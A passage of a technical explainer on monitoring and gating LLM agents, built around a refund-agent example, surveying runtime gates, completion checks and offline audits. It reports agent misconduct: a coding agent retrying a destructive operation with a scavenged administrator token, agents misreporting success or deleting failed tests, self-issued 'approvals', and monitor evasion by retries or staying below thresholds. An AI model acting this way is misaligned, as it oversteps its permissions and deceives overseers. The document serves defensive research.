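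The audit may also be too strict. GPT-OSS-20B completed about 107 tasks without a verifier, and the audit found a violation in every one. The audit's definition of a violation includes any identifier that doesn't come from data the agent has retrieved. Read literally, this would include an order number the customer typed. Sah and colleagues cross-checked the labels with GPT-OSS-20B, which was one of the two models under test.

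Sah and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to agents that can't recover after a rejection. Their figures only partly support this. Agents completed 18.7% of runs with a verifier rejection but no tool error, compared with 21.3% of runs with neither. A rejection alone therefore made little difference, and the low recovery rate mostly reflects how rarely these agents completed tasks in general. Completion fell to 7.7% in runs with both a rejection and a tool error.

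The rule that accepts an action after three rejections has little effect on the completion rate. Only 28 runs reached that point, and one of them succeeded. Counting all 28 as failures would lower the rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. Allowing longer conversations would not help much. In retail, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 added two points, and raising it further added nothing.

The verifier applies its rules turn by turn and keeps no persistent record of which facts it has established, a limitation that is harder to assess. Sah and colleagues propose a gate that checks every identifier against earlier tool results. This gate would have stopped the "John Doe" search, but it should also accept identifiers from the customer's messages so that it doesn't block ordinary requests.

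#### Evidence from other agents

The August 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* treats the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely as its most consequential empirical finding, but notes that the verifier-tax result comes from a single study and needs replication. It gives seven of its nine principal claims the lowest certainty rating, meaning further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Another study in the survey reduced a household agent's unsafe actions by 65%, but across the field, the guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short sequences.

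Stronger agents seem to lose less when a gate checks their actions. In the SOPBench comparison by Xiao and colleagues, compiled rules stopped almost none of the agent's permitted tasks, while a second model judging each call stopped most of them, so the kind of gate can matter as much as the agent. Zheng and colleagues found that agents nearly always complied after a block that came with a reason, but the researchers followed each agent for at most five more steps. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, gates did not significantly reduce forbidden writes.

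Current coding agents also attempt fewer forbidden actions. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), from November, agents without a gate crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. When agents ran with a gate, it denied requests in only 5 of 90 steps. One of the gated agents tried a destructive operation seven times, using every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate refused each attempt, and the agent reported the attempts in its final message. A gate should count repeated denials, because one weak credential check could have let a later attempt succeed.

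### Choices in setting up a gate

It makes sense for the developer to start by gating actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If the gate reviews too many routine actions, OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises adjusting the sandbox first, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. Every exemption needs its own test, since almost half of the misses in the stress test came from actions that skipped the classifier. For the refund agent, even exempting customer searches carries a risk, because an invented search can undermine the identity check that R2 depends on, as the "John Doe" case shows.

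A gate can also warn the agent instead of blocking the action. Warnings suit rules with many legitimate exceptions, or duties that the agent still has time to meet. If the agent requests a second refund when it still has to send a notice, the gate could allow the refund and remind the agent about the notice. A payment limit needs a block because the agent may ignore a warning.

Asking a person for approval works best for rare and important decisions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This may be partly because most individual requests are harmless. Even so, an employee at the shop would probably decide more carefully if shown all the proposed refunds together than if asked about each one.

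The gate also needs a rule for when it can't reach a decision, for example because the classifier is unavailable or the agent keeps repeating a rejected request. It can fail open, which lets the action through, or fail closed, which stops it. Sah and colleagues' verifier fails open after three rejections. Fan and colleagues' gate fails closed when it has no specification for an argument. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and hands over to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

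For refunds, the shop should choose a gate that fails closed and passes the request to an employee, since a late refund is easier to correct than a wrong one. Failing closed on customer notices could breach R4. If the gate crashed after a refund and blocked every message until the run ended, the customer would never receive the notice.

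## Following obligations across a run while it is under way

A gate can fail closed and still let the agent overspend if it has no record of what the agent has already paid. To enforce R3, the gate needs an online monitor that stores the facts later verdicts depend on.

### What the monitor remembers

Most obligations need one or more of four kinds of state.

| State | Refund example | When it changes |
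|---|---|---|
| Counter | Euros refunded so far, for R3 | The agent pays a refund |
| Open duties | Refunds still waiting for a notice, for R4 | A refund adds an entry, and a notice with the same refund number removes it |
| Known values | Verified customers, for R2 | An identity check succeeds |
| Position in a workflow | Customer identified, order not yet found | The agent completes the current step |

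The next table follows the refund run with a monitor that can also block refunds. A, B and C are the three refunds.

| Step | Event | Total paid (euros) | Refunds without a notice | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify identity | 0 | None | Allow |
| 2 | Refund A, 180 | 180 | A | Allow |
| 3 | Notice for A | 180 | None | Allow |
| 4 | Refund B, 190 | 370 | B | Allow |
| 5 | Refund C, 170 | 370 | B | Block, because the total would be 540 |
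| 5, if the monitor can only raise an alarm | Refund C, 170 | 540 | B and C | Report a breach of R3 |

After the block, the agent can still send the notice for B and finish the run in compliance with R1 to R4. If the payment goes through, the run has permanently violated R3, and two notices are outstanding.

The monitor has to check the refund against the new total before committing that total. Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, evaluates a proposed call together with its effect on the counters and undoes the update if it rejects the call. If it didn't undo the update, refund C would stay in the total although the shop never paid it, and the gate would then refuse a permitted refund of 50 euros.

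### Safety and liveness

The monitor can block refund C under R3, but it has no comparable moment to act under R4. R3 is a safety property, so nothing later in the run can repair a breach. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985) defines the counterpart, a liveness property, as one that every partial run can be continued to satisfy. R4 is a liveness property because the agent could still send the missing notices, however many there are.

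Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a rule might say that the agent's next message after a refund must be the notice. The safety part forbids any other message after the refund and before the notice, which a gate can enforce. The liveness part requires the agent to send the notice eventually.

A deadline turns R4 into a safety property. Suppose the agent must send the notice within three actions of paying. If it hasn't done so in the first two, a gate can refuse any other third action, but an agent that stops after paying never reaches that action. A ten-minute deadline passes whether or not the agent acts, but by then the monitor can only report that the notice is missing.

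*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) gives a method for computing the three verdicts on unfinished runs. It translates a formula and its negation into two state machines and runs both on the trace. The verdict is "violated" once no continuation can satisfy the formula, "satisfied" once none can satisfy the negation, and "undecided" until then.

R4 stays undecided until the run ends, so this verdict is little help to an operator who wants to know whether a notice is outstanding. Xiao and colleagues therefore use a later version with four verdicts, which also show whether the run would comply if it stopped now. In the refund run, R4 is undecided after both step 3 and step 4, but it would pass if the run stopped after step 3 and fail if it stopped after step 4.

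### Stopping, holding back and inserting actions

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program and stop it before a forbidden step. This matches the earlier argument about beginnings of runs, since stopping the refund agent early can prevent an overpayment but can't produce a notice.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker extended the monitor in *Edit Automata* (2005) so that it can also suppress or insert actions. A monitor that can do both can hold actions back until the whole sequence is acceptable, then release them together. The same researchers later showed that such a monitor can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

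In theory, this enforces R4. When the agent requests a refund, the monitor holds the payment until the agent submits the notice, then releases both. If the agent never submits the notice, the shop pays no refund, so R4 is still satisfied.

Holding back an action is harder with a real agent than the theory suggests. The agent waits for a result from the refund tool before it continues, and it may need that result to write a truthful notice. The payment could also fail after the notice has gone out. The shop can avoid some of these problems by offering one tool that takes the refund amount and the notice text, pays the refund, and then sends the notice.

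Insertion is simpler if a standard text is enough. The application sends the notice itself whenever a payment succeeds, so the duty no longer depends on the agent. Insertion doesn't work for duties that need someone else's judgement or cooperation. A monitor can't supply a customer's decision, for example, or restart a phone that only the customer can reach.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

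When a monitor rejects a call, the agent has to find a better one. Agent-C, from Kamath and colleagues, instead checks each call as part of generating it. A solver tests whether the trace, with the proposed call added, can still continue in some way that satisfies the rules. If it can't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the text of the call and continue from there. Commercial providers don't give access to all the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C must ask for a new call. The small model Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of retail tasks within the rules when Agent-C went back, compared with 36.5% when it asked for a new call. Going back also discarded far less text.

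The experiments used τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. Every run with Agent-C followed the encoded rules. The table counts a task as completed only if the run also followed those rules.

| Model and domain | Runs within the rules, without Agent-C | Tasks completed, without Agent-C | Tasks completed, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
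| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Perfect compliance follows almost directly from the design, since Agent-C blocks calls that break the rules it encodes. The completion rates are more informative. Qwen3-32B's rate roughly doubled, which suggests that many of its failed runs needed only a different next call. The stronger models gained between 1.5 and 4.8 percentage points. Agent-C increased Qwen3-32B's average time on ordinary tasks from 333 to 480 seconds.

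Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run complies and Agent-C adds a tool call, the run still complies, meaning that some continuation could satisfy the rules. A refund without a notice passes this test, because the notice could still follow. Agent-C therefore runs the solver once more when the model stops calling tools, with an end marker added to the trace. If a required call is still missing, the run ends in an error state instead of a safe one. The guarantee of full compliance covers only runs that end in a safe state.

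### A check before the agent may finish

An error state shows the operator that a duty is open, but only after the run has ended. The check is more useful if the application treats the agent's claim to have finished as a request it can refuse. In the refund run, the agent tries to finish after the gate has blocked refund C. The monitor finds refund B on the list of open duties, returns "notice for refund B is missing", and keeps the run going. If the agent sends the notice and asks again, the run can end.

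ContrAgent reports every open duty to the agent in this way at the end of a session, and records a failure if the agent leaves one unmet. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also refuses the agent's claim of success while a duty is open. Before the agent reads any outside content, a model turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions, the required steps, the evidence each argument needs and the conditions for completion. A program checks the contract for consistency. A ledger then marks each required step as pending, active, verified or waived.

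A step counts as verified only when there is evidence that it happened. Permission to send a notice doesn't fulfil the duty to send it, and neither does calling the mail tool. TraceGrant compares the actual call with the permitted one, checks that the tool succeeded, and tests any conditions on the result. It accepts the claim of success only if every mandatory step is verified or waived.

To test this, the researchers built 126 cases from 21 AgentDojo tasks. In 63 of them, an action failed, ran with the wrong arguments or had the wrong effect. In another 24, the agent claimed success too early or after doing only part of the task. TraceGrant detected all 63 faults and blocked all 24 claims. A version that marked each step as done as soon as it sent the call detected none of the faults and accepted 58.2% of the false completions. With only the final check removed, TraceGrant still detected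 every fault but accepted every false completion.

No attacks succeeded in AgentDojo's 949 attack cases, compared with 9.6% without a defence. The agent completed 80.7% of ordinary tasks, down from 85.3%, but under attack it completed 77.3%, up from 73.1%. Average time per task rose by about a third.

Attackers who knew the design did better, succeeding in 2 of 100 attempts. In one, the attacker changed the account number and amount in a bill that the user had asked the agent to pay. The evidence came from the right file, the payment matched it, and the ledger closed the duty correctly, but the money went to the attacker. In the other, the contract required no evidence for an optional field that held the recipient. An earlier comparison with hand-written contracts had found none of the 97 generated contracts too permissive, so the hand-written ones may have had the same gap.

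#### Why a final check can't make the agent act

Blocking an agent from finishing doesn't ensure that it completes its work. In the same completion tests, TraceGrant's agent completed only 79.3% of the ordinary cases and 77.8% of those where it had to recover from a legitimate failure. Xiao and colleagues saw the problem in their healthcare tasks, where completion fell from 90% to 83%. The agent received the message explaining the block and could have tried again but didn't.

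An agent can also stop without sending a final message if the process crashes, the budget runs out, or the customer leaves before answering a necessary question. A check that waits for that message will then never run. The application needs a timer outside the agent that closes abandoned runs, sends any notices it can send automatically, and passes the remaining duties to an employee.

The final check also needs a limit on repeated refusals, or an agent that can't meet a duty will loop. At the limit, the run should end as incomplete, with the unmet duties listed. This leaves R4 broken, but somebody at the shop can still write to the customer.

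### When the monitor has to run

The final check and the refund gate act only at a few chosen points, so anything the agent does between those points goes unchecked. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) shows when these gaps matter.

A partial run is valid if some continuation would complete the procedure correctly. A first deviation is an agent action that makes a valid partial run invalid. The theorem assumes that the verifier is perfect, that the agent must obey its refusals, and that user replies and tool results don't themselves break the procedure. Then the verifier keeps every run valid if and only if it is invoked before every possible first deviation.

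The proof starts from the empty run, which is valid. If the verifier runs before every possible first deviation, it blocks each one, so the run stays valid after every action. If the verifier doesn't run before one of these deviations, there is a run in which the agent takes that wrong step. A later check can examine what happened, but no further actions can make that run valid again.

A guard that checks only data-changing calls is therefore enough only if the first deviation in a run is always such a call. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the first deviation is often something else. The agent has to diagnose a fault before it tells the customer to reset a setting, and then verify that the reset worked. The first wrong step may be a message that gives an instruction too early, and in some tasks the agent makes no data-changing calls at all. Of the 50 requirements in the telecom policy, 27 call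 for a step after the outcome of another required step, compared with 2 of 43 in the airline policy and 1 of 28 in the retail policy.

The theorem guarantees that a run stays repairable, but not that the agent will complete it. A refund without its notice is a valid partial run, so a perfect verifier would let it pass. The final check helps here because it treats "I have finished" as an action, which can itself be a first deviation.

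#### How PolicyGuide works

PolicyGuide translates a written policy into a graph of steps once, before any runs. A second model, the verifier, runs after each user message and before the agent responds. For every open request, it starts from the stored position in the graph and moves forward through the steps that the conversation and tool results have satisfied. It stops at the first unsatisfied step and sends the agent instructions on what to do. Ordinary code stores the positions, so they don't depend on the model's memory.

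A customer's claim to be eligible for something doesn't satisfy a step until a tool result confirms it, but the customer's own words count for choices and consent.

Kang and colleagues ran each task four times with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. The table shows the share of tasks in which all four attempts succeeded. PolicyGuard, an earlier system by the same researchers, checks only calls that change data, but it reads the full conversation for each check.

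| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Retail, 114 tasks | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Telecom, 114 tasks | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Mean of the three domains | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Nearly all the advantage over PolicyGuard comes from telecom, as one would expect from the theorem. The differences between the two in airline and retail could be due to chance. For a policy like the shop's, where most rules don't need to be checked until the agent requests a refund, a guard on the refund call may do almost as well.

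Success in this table depends on the final state of the database and the content of the answers, so a run can pass with its steps in the wrong order. The researchers therefore also checked the order of events in 160 telecom runs per system. With PolicyGuide, the agent completed 142 tasks and followed the procedure throughout in 90 of those. Without a guard, it completed 79 and followed the procedure in 28 of those. With PolicyGuard, it completed 88 and followed the procedure in 21 of those.

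PolicyGuide also did better against users who made false claims to get forbidden changes. These users succeeded in 8.7% of attempts under PolicyGuide, compared with 12.5% under PolicyGuard and 20.0% with no guard, but the test had only 20 tasks.

#### What the graph and the verifier each contribute

Two variants each remove one part of the system. In the first, the agent receives the graph in its prompt and has to follow it without the external verifier. In the second, the verifier uses the policy text instead of the graph. The airline figures cover all 50 tasks, while the retail and telecom figures each cover a subset of 40.

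| Share of tasks with four successes | No guard | Agent with the graph | Verifier with the policy text | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Retail | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Telecom | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

Giving the agent the graph helped little in two domains and made results worse in retail. Giving the verifier only the policy text helped somewhat in airline and telecom, but the large gain in telecom required both the verifier and the graph. With only the text, the verifier has no stored position from which to resume a long diagnosis.

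The agent with the graph did better on one measure, the share of successful telecom runs that followed the procedure. It followed the procedure in 63 of its 78 successful runs (81%), compared with 90 of 142 (63%) for PolicyGuide. But the two sets of runs may differ in difficulty, because PolicyGuide completed many tasks that the agent with the graph failed.

#### The limit of the advisory gate

PolicyGuide doesn't meet the conditions of its own theorem, because its verifier is a fallible model and runs after user messages rather than before every action. This timing partly explains 8 of its 18 failed runs in the telecom audit. In those runs, the agent said it would transfer the customer to a person but didn't, and the verifier couldn't intervene until the next user message.

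PolicyGuide's refusals don't bind the agent either. It removes the first unauthorised data-changing call after each user message and runs the verifier again, then switches this block off until the user writes again so that the agent can recover without repeated interruptions. In a test that forced retries at 13 saved points in conversations, the gate stopped every initial call but let through all 13 immediate retries. It also let through all 130 calls when ten retries were forced at each point.

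With the refund agent, such a gate would block the 170-euro refund at step 5 but allow it if the agent asked again. R3 needs a gate that stays closed as long as the refund would exceed the limit. Advice works better for steps that the agent can take in more than one acceptable way, such as asking a customer for missing details.

### Dependency graphs and partial paths

Counters and workflow positions treat the run as one sequence of events, which becomes misleading when several agents work in the same run. Suppose one agent reads a salary file while another emails a public price list to a supplier. If the log happens to record the read first, a rule that forbids outside emails after reading confidential data blocks the email, even though the second agent never saw the salaries.

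The system from Palumbo and colleagues, first called PCAS and now FORGE, replaces the linear log with a graph of which events may have influenced which others. It links each agent's events in order, each message to whatever its recipient does after reading it, and each tool call to its result and any later event that uses the result. It treats two events with no path between them as simultaneous, whatever their order in the log.

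Before an action runs, the system follows the graph backwards from it. In the salary example, no path leads from the file to the email, so the email can go out. If the first agent messages the second after reading the file, a path exists, and the gate blocks the email when its content also depends on untrusted input. The graph records only possible influence, so once an agent has read a confidential file, the file counts as a possible influence on everything the agent does afterwards, even an email that mentions none of the file's contents.

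According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across leading models, with no violations in the runs it controlled. Palumbo and colleagues report about the same security on AgentDojo as methods that track the flow of information, with substantially more tasks completed. These results depend on a complete record of connections. If one agent passes data to another through a shared folder that the software doesn't track, the record lacks that path and the gate allows the leak.

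A graph answers yes or no, but some policies are about degrees of risk. Kaptein and colleagues, whose policies depend on the partial path and the proposed action, let each policy return a probability of violation between 0 and 1. With πⱼ as the probability from policy j, the combined score is

v = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ).

The combined score is one minus the product, over all policies, of one minus each policy's score. Depending on thresholds that the organisation sets, the software lets the action pass, steers the agent (for example by asking for approval) or blocks the action. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, so the software may block an action even though every individual score is low. The formula also treats the policies as independent, although several may react to the same fact.

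The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It describes software from Kyvvu, a company where two of the paper's authors work. The software's scores so far indicate severity, not measured probabilities. The paper warns that an agent that can see its scores could learn to keep every step below the threshold. A fixed limit such as R3 can be checked without a probability, and the shop would gain nothing by adding one.

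### Memory and simultaneous actions

R3 needs only its running total, while the list for R4 grows with the number of open notices and shrinks as the agent sends them. For each rule, ContrAgent keeps a formula for what the rest of the run has to satisfy and rewrites it after each event. The time per event depends on the rules, not the length of the trace, and the check took 0.16 milliseconds per call on AgentDojo. The rewriting can detect a permanent violation later than the earliest possible moment, so a rule that has to stop a payment needs a test for this delay.

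Monitors that use a language model cost much more. PolicyGuide's verifier reads 23,000 to 32,000 tokens at each check, though the provider can reuse most of them from earlier calls. The verifier adds $0.34 to $0.56 per task and makes tasks take about five and a half times as long.

The stored state has to survive a crash. If the refund monitor restarts with a total of 0 after the agent has paid 370 euros, it will allow another 500. The monitor should either save the total before each payment or rebuild it from the log before accepting new requests.

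A correct counter can also fail when requests are simultaneous. Suppose two agents share the refund run after step 4 and each requests 100 euros at the same moment. If both checks read the total of 370 before either payment updates it, each calculates a new total of 470. The shop pays both refunds, and the actual total reaches 570. A single agent can cause the same error if its model requests two refunds in one reply and the application runs them in parallel.

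The monitor can prevent this by checking the limit and reserving the amount in one indivisible step. The first request then raises the reserved total to 470, and the second request fails the check. If a payment definitely fails, the monitor releases the reserved amount. If the payment service doesn't answer, the amount should stay reserved until somebody knows whether the money went out.

TraceGrant uses a similar method for single actions, with a one-time permit, but Liao and colleagues leave runs with several agents to future work. Kyvvu's software shares facts between agents, but its copies can briefly be out of sync, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents act at once. They suggest stricter coordination for the most sensitive rules, which would add some delay.

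R4 needs shared state for another reason. One agent may pay the refund while another writes the notice, so both have to use the same list of open duties. The run ends only when the last agent has finished. A monitor that gives its final verdict when the first agent stops could report the notice as missing when the other agent is about to send it.

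## Verifying a recorded run after it has ended

Once the last agent in a run has stopped, no further notice can arrive, so a monitor can replace its "inconclusive" verdict on R4 with a final one. An offline check also has more time than a gate, because no customer is waiting for the answer. It can also use records that did not exist while the agent was working.

### Checking two refund runs

Suppose the shop's auditor checks the refund run together with a second run from the same day. The second customer bought the same three products and made the same three complaints with the same evidence. Only the customer differs. In both runs, the agent verified the customer's identity first and sent a notice after the first refund, but not after the other two. The amounts, in euros, were:

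| Complaint | First customer | Second customer |
|---|---|---|
| First product | 180 (refund A) | 180 (refund D) |
| Second product | 190 (refund B) | 120 (refund E) |
| Third product | 170 (refund C) | 170 (refund F) |
| Total | 540 | 470 |

The auditor works through five steps:

1. Fix the policy version.
2. Normalise the trace.
3. Run the monitors.
4. Reconcile the trace with outside records.
5. Review the findings.

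The auditor should check the run against the policy version in force when the agent acted. If the shop has since lowered the limit in R1 to 175 euros, refunds A, B and D would fail today's rule, but they complied with the one in force then. The auditor also has to keep fixed whatever is used to turn the policy into verdicts, such as the formulas and the list of tools that count as payments. For R5, this includes the definition of "like circumstances", which the shop should settle before anyone looks at the amounts. An auditor who has already seen 190 and 120 can usually find some difference between two customers that would excuse the gap.

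Normalising means converting the log into one list of events in a fixed format. The shop's software may have split a run into several pieces, or recorded one refund under two names. If the refund tool timed out and the application tried again, two log entries may describe a single payment. The auditor should keep the original log, since the conversion can discard information that another rule needs. For their most general rules, Kekatos and colleagues kept only the type of each action and the run it belonged to. R1 couldn't be checked from a list like that, because it needs the amount.

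The monitors then give these verdicts:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Satisfied, largest refund 190 | Satisfied, largest refund 180 |
| R2 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| R3 | Violated at refund C | Satisfied |
| R4 | Violated, no notice for B or C | Violated, no notice for E or F |

R5 is judged on the two runs together. The customers made the same complaint about the second product, but one got 190 euros and the other got 120, so the pair of runs violates R5.

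#### Reconciling the trace with outside records

These verdicts still depend on the trace being accurate. The auditor compares it with the payment provider's list and the mail server's log, corrects any errors and runs the monitors again. Suppose the provider's list shows that refund C bounced because the customer's card was closed. Then only 370 euros left the shop, and the agent broke R3 only if the rule limits attempted refunds as well as completed ones.

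*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA, a system in which each test has a small program that checks the run after it ends. The program reads the trace and the state of the environment, such as the files and service records the agent left behind. It reports a violation only if the agent's actions produced the harmful result. Feng, Lin and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for treating an unsafe request, an attempt or a statement of intent as if the harm had happened.

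VERA also records each tool result twice, once as the tool produced it and once as the agent received it. The two versions differ if an attacker tampered with the result in between. Under R2, for example, a forged "identity confirmed" could lead the agent to pay an unverified customer. The payment would still break the rule, but a reviewer with both versions could see that the shop needs to repair the connection to the identity tool before blaming the agent.

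The auditor has to check the agent's own summary of the run like any other claim. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted a test it failed to convert. Others claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work when it had not.

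#### Reviewing the findings

For each reported violation, a reviewer decides whether the agent broke the rule, the rule is wrong or the record is wrong. In the refund runs, the reports are correct. An employee can still send the four missing notices to help the customers, but both runs remain in breach of R4 because it required the notices before the runs ended.

The R5 violation is harder to correct because the monitor's result doesn't show which of the two refunds was wrong. If the shop paid the second customer another 70 euros, that customer would also have received 540 euros, more than R3 allows an agent to pay in one run. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide what refund the complaint warranted.

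### Verdicts that depend on later facts

Some evidence becomes available only after the run has ended. Suppose the third complaint was about a parcel that the first customer reported as lost, and a week after the refund the carrier's records show that the customer received it the day before writing in. An online monitor could not have used those records because the shop didn't have them during the run.

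Whether the refund was a breach then depends on how the shop wrote the rule. If the rule is "refund only parcels that are lost", the agent broke it. If the rule is "refund a parcel only if the tracking page shows no delivery", the agent complied, provided that the page showed none at the time. An auditor therefore has to separate the facts the agent could have looked up from those that emerged later, because otherwise a successful fraud will look like carelessness by the agent.

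Later facts can also show that a flagged action was acceptable. The payee rule flags a legitimate first payment to a new supplier, but a week later the supplier's receipt can show that the money went to the right place. The gate would have had to stop the payment or refer it to someone.

### Hyperproperties

R5 is what Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named a hyperproperty. A hyperproperty is a set of allowed collections of traces, rather than a set of allowed traces like an ordinary property. R5 allows a collection that contains only the first refund run or only the second, but forbids any collection that contains both.

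With T as the set of recorded runs, R5 can be written as

∀ t, t′ ∈ T: alike(t, t′) → refunds(t) = refunds(t′).

In words, for any two runs in the collection, if the customers' circumstances are alike, the refunds are equal. This formula mentions two traces, t and t′, while those for R1 to R4 mention only one.

Two runs are enough to prove a breach of R5, and no later run can undo it, but proving that the shop complied requires checking all of its runs. A thousand runs form 499,500 pairs. If the shop has sorted complaints into fixed categories, the auditor can check that all refunds in each category are the same amount instead of comparing every pair.

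Other comparisons can't be reduced to pairs of runs. Suppose the shop required the average refunds in two countries to stay within 5% of each other. Two customers could get very different amounts without breaking this rule, and later refunds could bring the averages back within 5% after a larger gap. The verdict depends on which runs the auditor counts, so the rule has to specify a period.

Security researchers use hyperproperties to state that a system keeps data secret. If two runs differ only in the secret data, an outsider should see the same thing in both. A single recorded run isn't enough to check this, because it doesn't show what the outsider would have seen with different secret data. To test an agent that can read salary data, a developer could run the same request twice with different salaries and compare the emails the agent sends outside the company.

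Such comparisons are harder to interpret when the agent uses a language model, because it can answer the same request differently by chance. A chance difference still violates R5, since the second customer got 70 euros less either way. But a developer can't tell from the two recordings whether the customer's name affected the refund. To find out, they would have to run the agent many times with each name and compare the distributions of refunds.

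A gate can do part of this if it has access to earlier runs. It could hold the 120-euro refund and report that the last customer with this complaint got 190 euros. But when the agent paid the first customer, there was no earlier refund to compare with. A gate that forced every later refund to match the first would repeat any mistake in it.

### Checks that are easier offline

Many other checks could run online but are easier to do on a recording, partly because some are slow. Monitors for temporal logic are rarely too slow to run online. MonPoly, the monitor that Kekatos and colleagues used, processed at least 52,000 events per second. Judging text takes longer. A person can read every notice the agent sent in a week to see whether it explains the reason for the refund, but customers would not wait for that review to get their notices.

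An auditor can also run a second monitor written by other people. Kekatos and colleagues checked the STAC attack chains with four programs: their own, MonPoly, a version of MonPoly whose algorithm has a computer-checked proof of correctness, and DejaVu, which evaluates formulas by a different method. All four flagged the same 347 of the 483 chains, which is good evidence that none of them evaluates the formula wrongly. The agreement doesn't test the formula itself or the conversion of the recordings into the log that all four read. If the programs had disagreed, the researchers could have taken as long as they needed to find out why, whereas a gate would have had to act on one of the results immediately.

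The third advantage is that a recording can be checked again. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected the keywords that had misclassified some tools, they repeated the check without running any agents. The share of successful AgentDojo attacks detected rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the benign firing rate fell from 31.7% to 29.3%. If the shop discovered that its monitor for R4 had been accepting one notice for any number of refunds, it could correct the formula and search all its stored runs for customers who never got a notice.

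When the shop corrects a faulty translation of R4, the breaches the new check finds in old runs are real, because those runs were always subject to the correct reading of R4. If the shop instead tightens the policy and applies the new version to old runs, the result is only an estimate of how often the new rule would have fired.

### Right result, wrong procedure

As the PolicyGuide tests showed, a run can reach the right final state even when the agent breaks policy along the way. If the agent pays a refund without checking the customer's identity and the customer happens to be genuine, the final database is correct. The agent has still broken R2, and if it skips the check again, it may refund an impostor.

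*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich et al., 2026) found hidden violations in 8 to 17% of the cases where an agent changed data, even though the final state was correct. A test that checks only the final state would count all of these cases as successes.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) presents AgentPex, a tool that looks for these violations without a hand-written policy. It extracts rules of behaviour from the agent's prompt and system instructions, then checks traces against them. On 424 traces from τ²-bench's telecom, retail and airline tasks, it found violations that outcome-based scoring had missed and showed differences in how models behaved. A company that has only a prompt can start this way with little effort. But AgentPex can check only the rules it finds in the prompt, so it can't check the 500-euro limit if the shop never put that limit in the agent's instructions.

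An audit of refunds therefore has to check the procedure and the result separately. The auditor can use the trace to see whether the agent verified the customer first, and the provider's list to see where the money went.

### Replaying recorded attacks

The largest part of the study by Kekatos and colleagues measures how well offline monitors detect attacks. They wrote five general obligations, each requiring an earlier approval for one kind of action: destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device.

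A script converted every recorded run into a list of events, and a monitor checked the list. In one STAC chain, the agent called four tools named `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The script dropped the first two, which only read data, and recorded the others as an approval followed by a destructive action. The monitor reported nothing because the approval came first. Every STAC chain is an attack, so the monitor should have reported this one. The agent had made the "approval" call itself, and the monitor could not distinguish that call from a person's consent.

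| Recordings | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| 483 STAC attack chains | 71.8% |
| 301 unsafe R-Judge records | 23.6% |
| 123 harmless AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o | 29.3% |
| 270 safe R-Judge records | 16.3% |

The figure for unsafe R-Judge records is low because most of the harm in them is in the text, such as bad advice or false information, and the rules check only the types of action. The rate at which the rules flag harmless GPT-4o runs could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%, because the test had few such runs. Across 22 models in AgentDojo, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of harmless runs.

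#### Why the rules only spotted risky actions

Because these recordings almost never contain approvals, the rules in effect fired on any risky action, as a list of forbidden keywords would have.

The results by task type fit this explanation. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, both attackers and ordinary users want to move money, so the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, where few actions move money or send data out, they flagged 16.5% and 11.1%.

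Attacks are much rarer in real use than in a test set, which makes false alarms more of a burden. If one run in 100 were a successful attack, a reviewer who opened every flagged run would find about one attack for every 42 runs opened. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the five rules can help sort runs for human review but shouldn't block actions.

#### What checking the history added

The researchers then replaced two of the general rules with rules that use the run's history. One is the payee rule, and the other flags an email only if the recipient has not appeared in an earlier tool result, for instance as a contact or a meeting participant.

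| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
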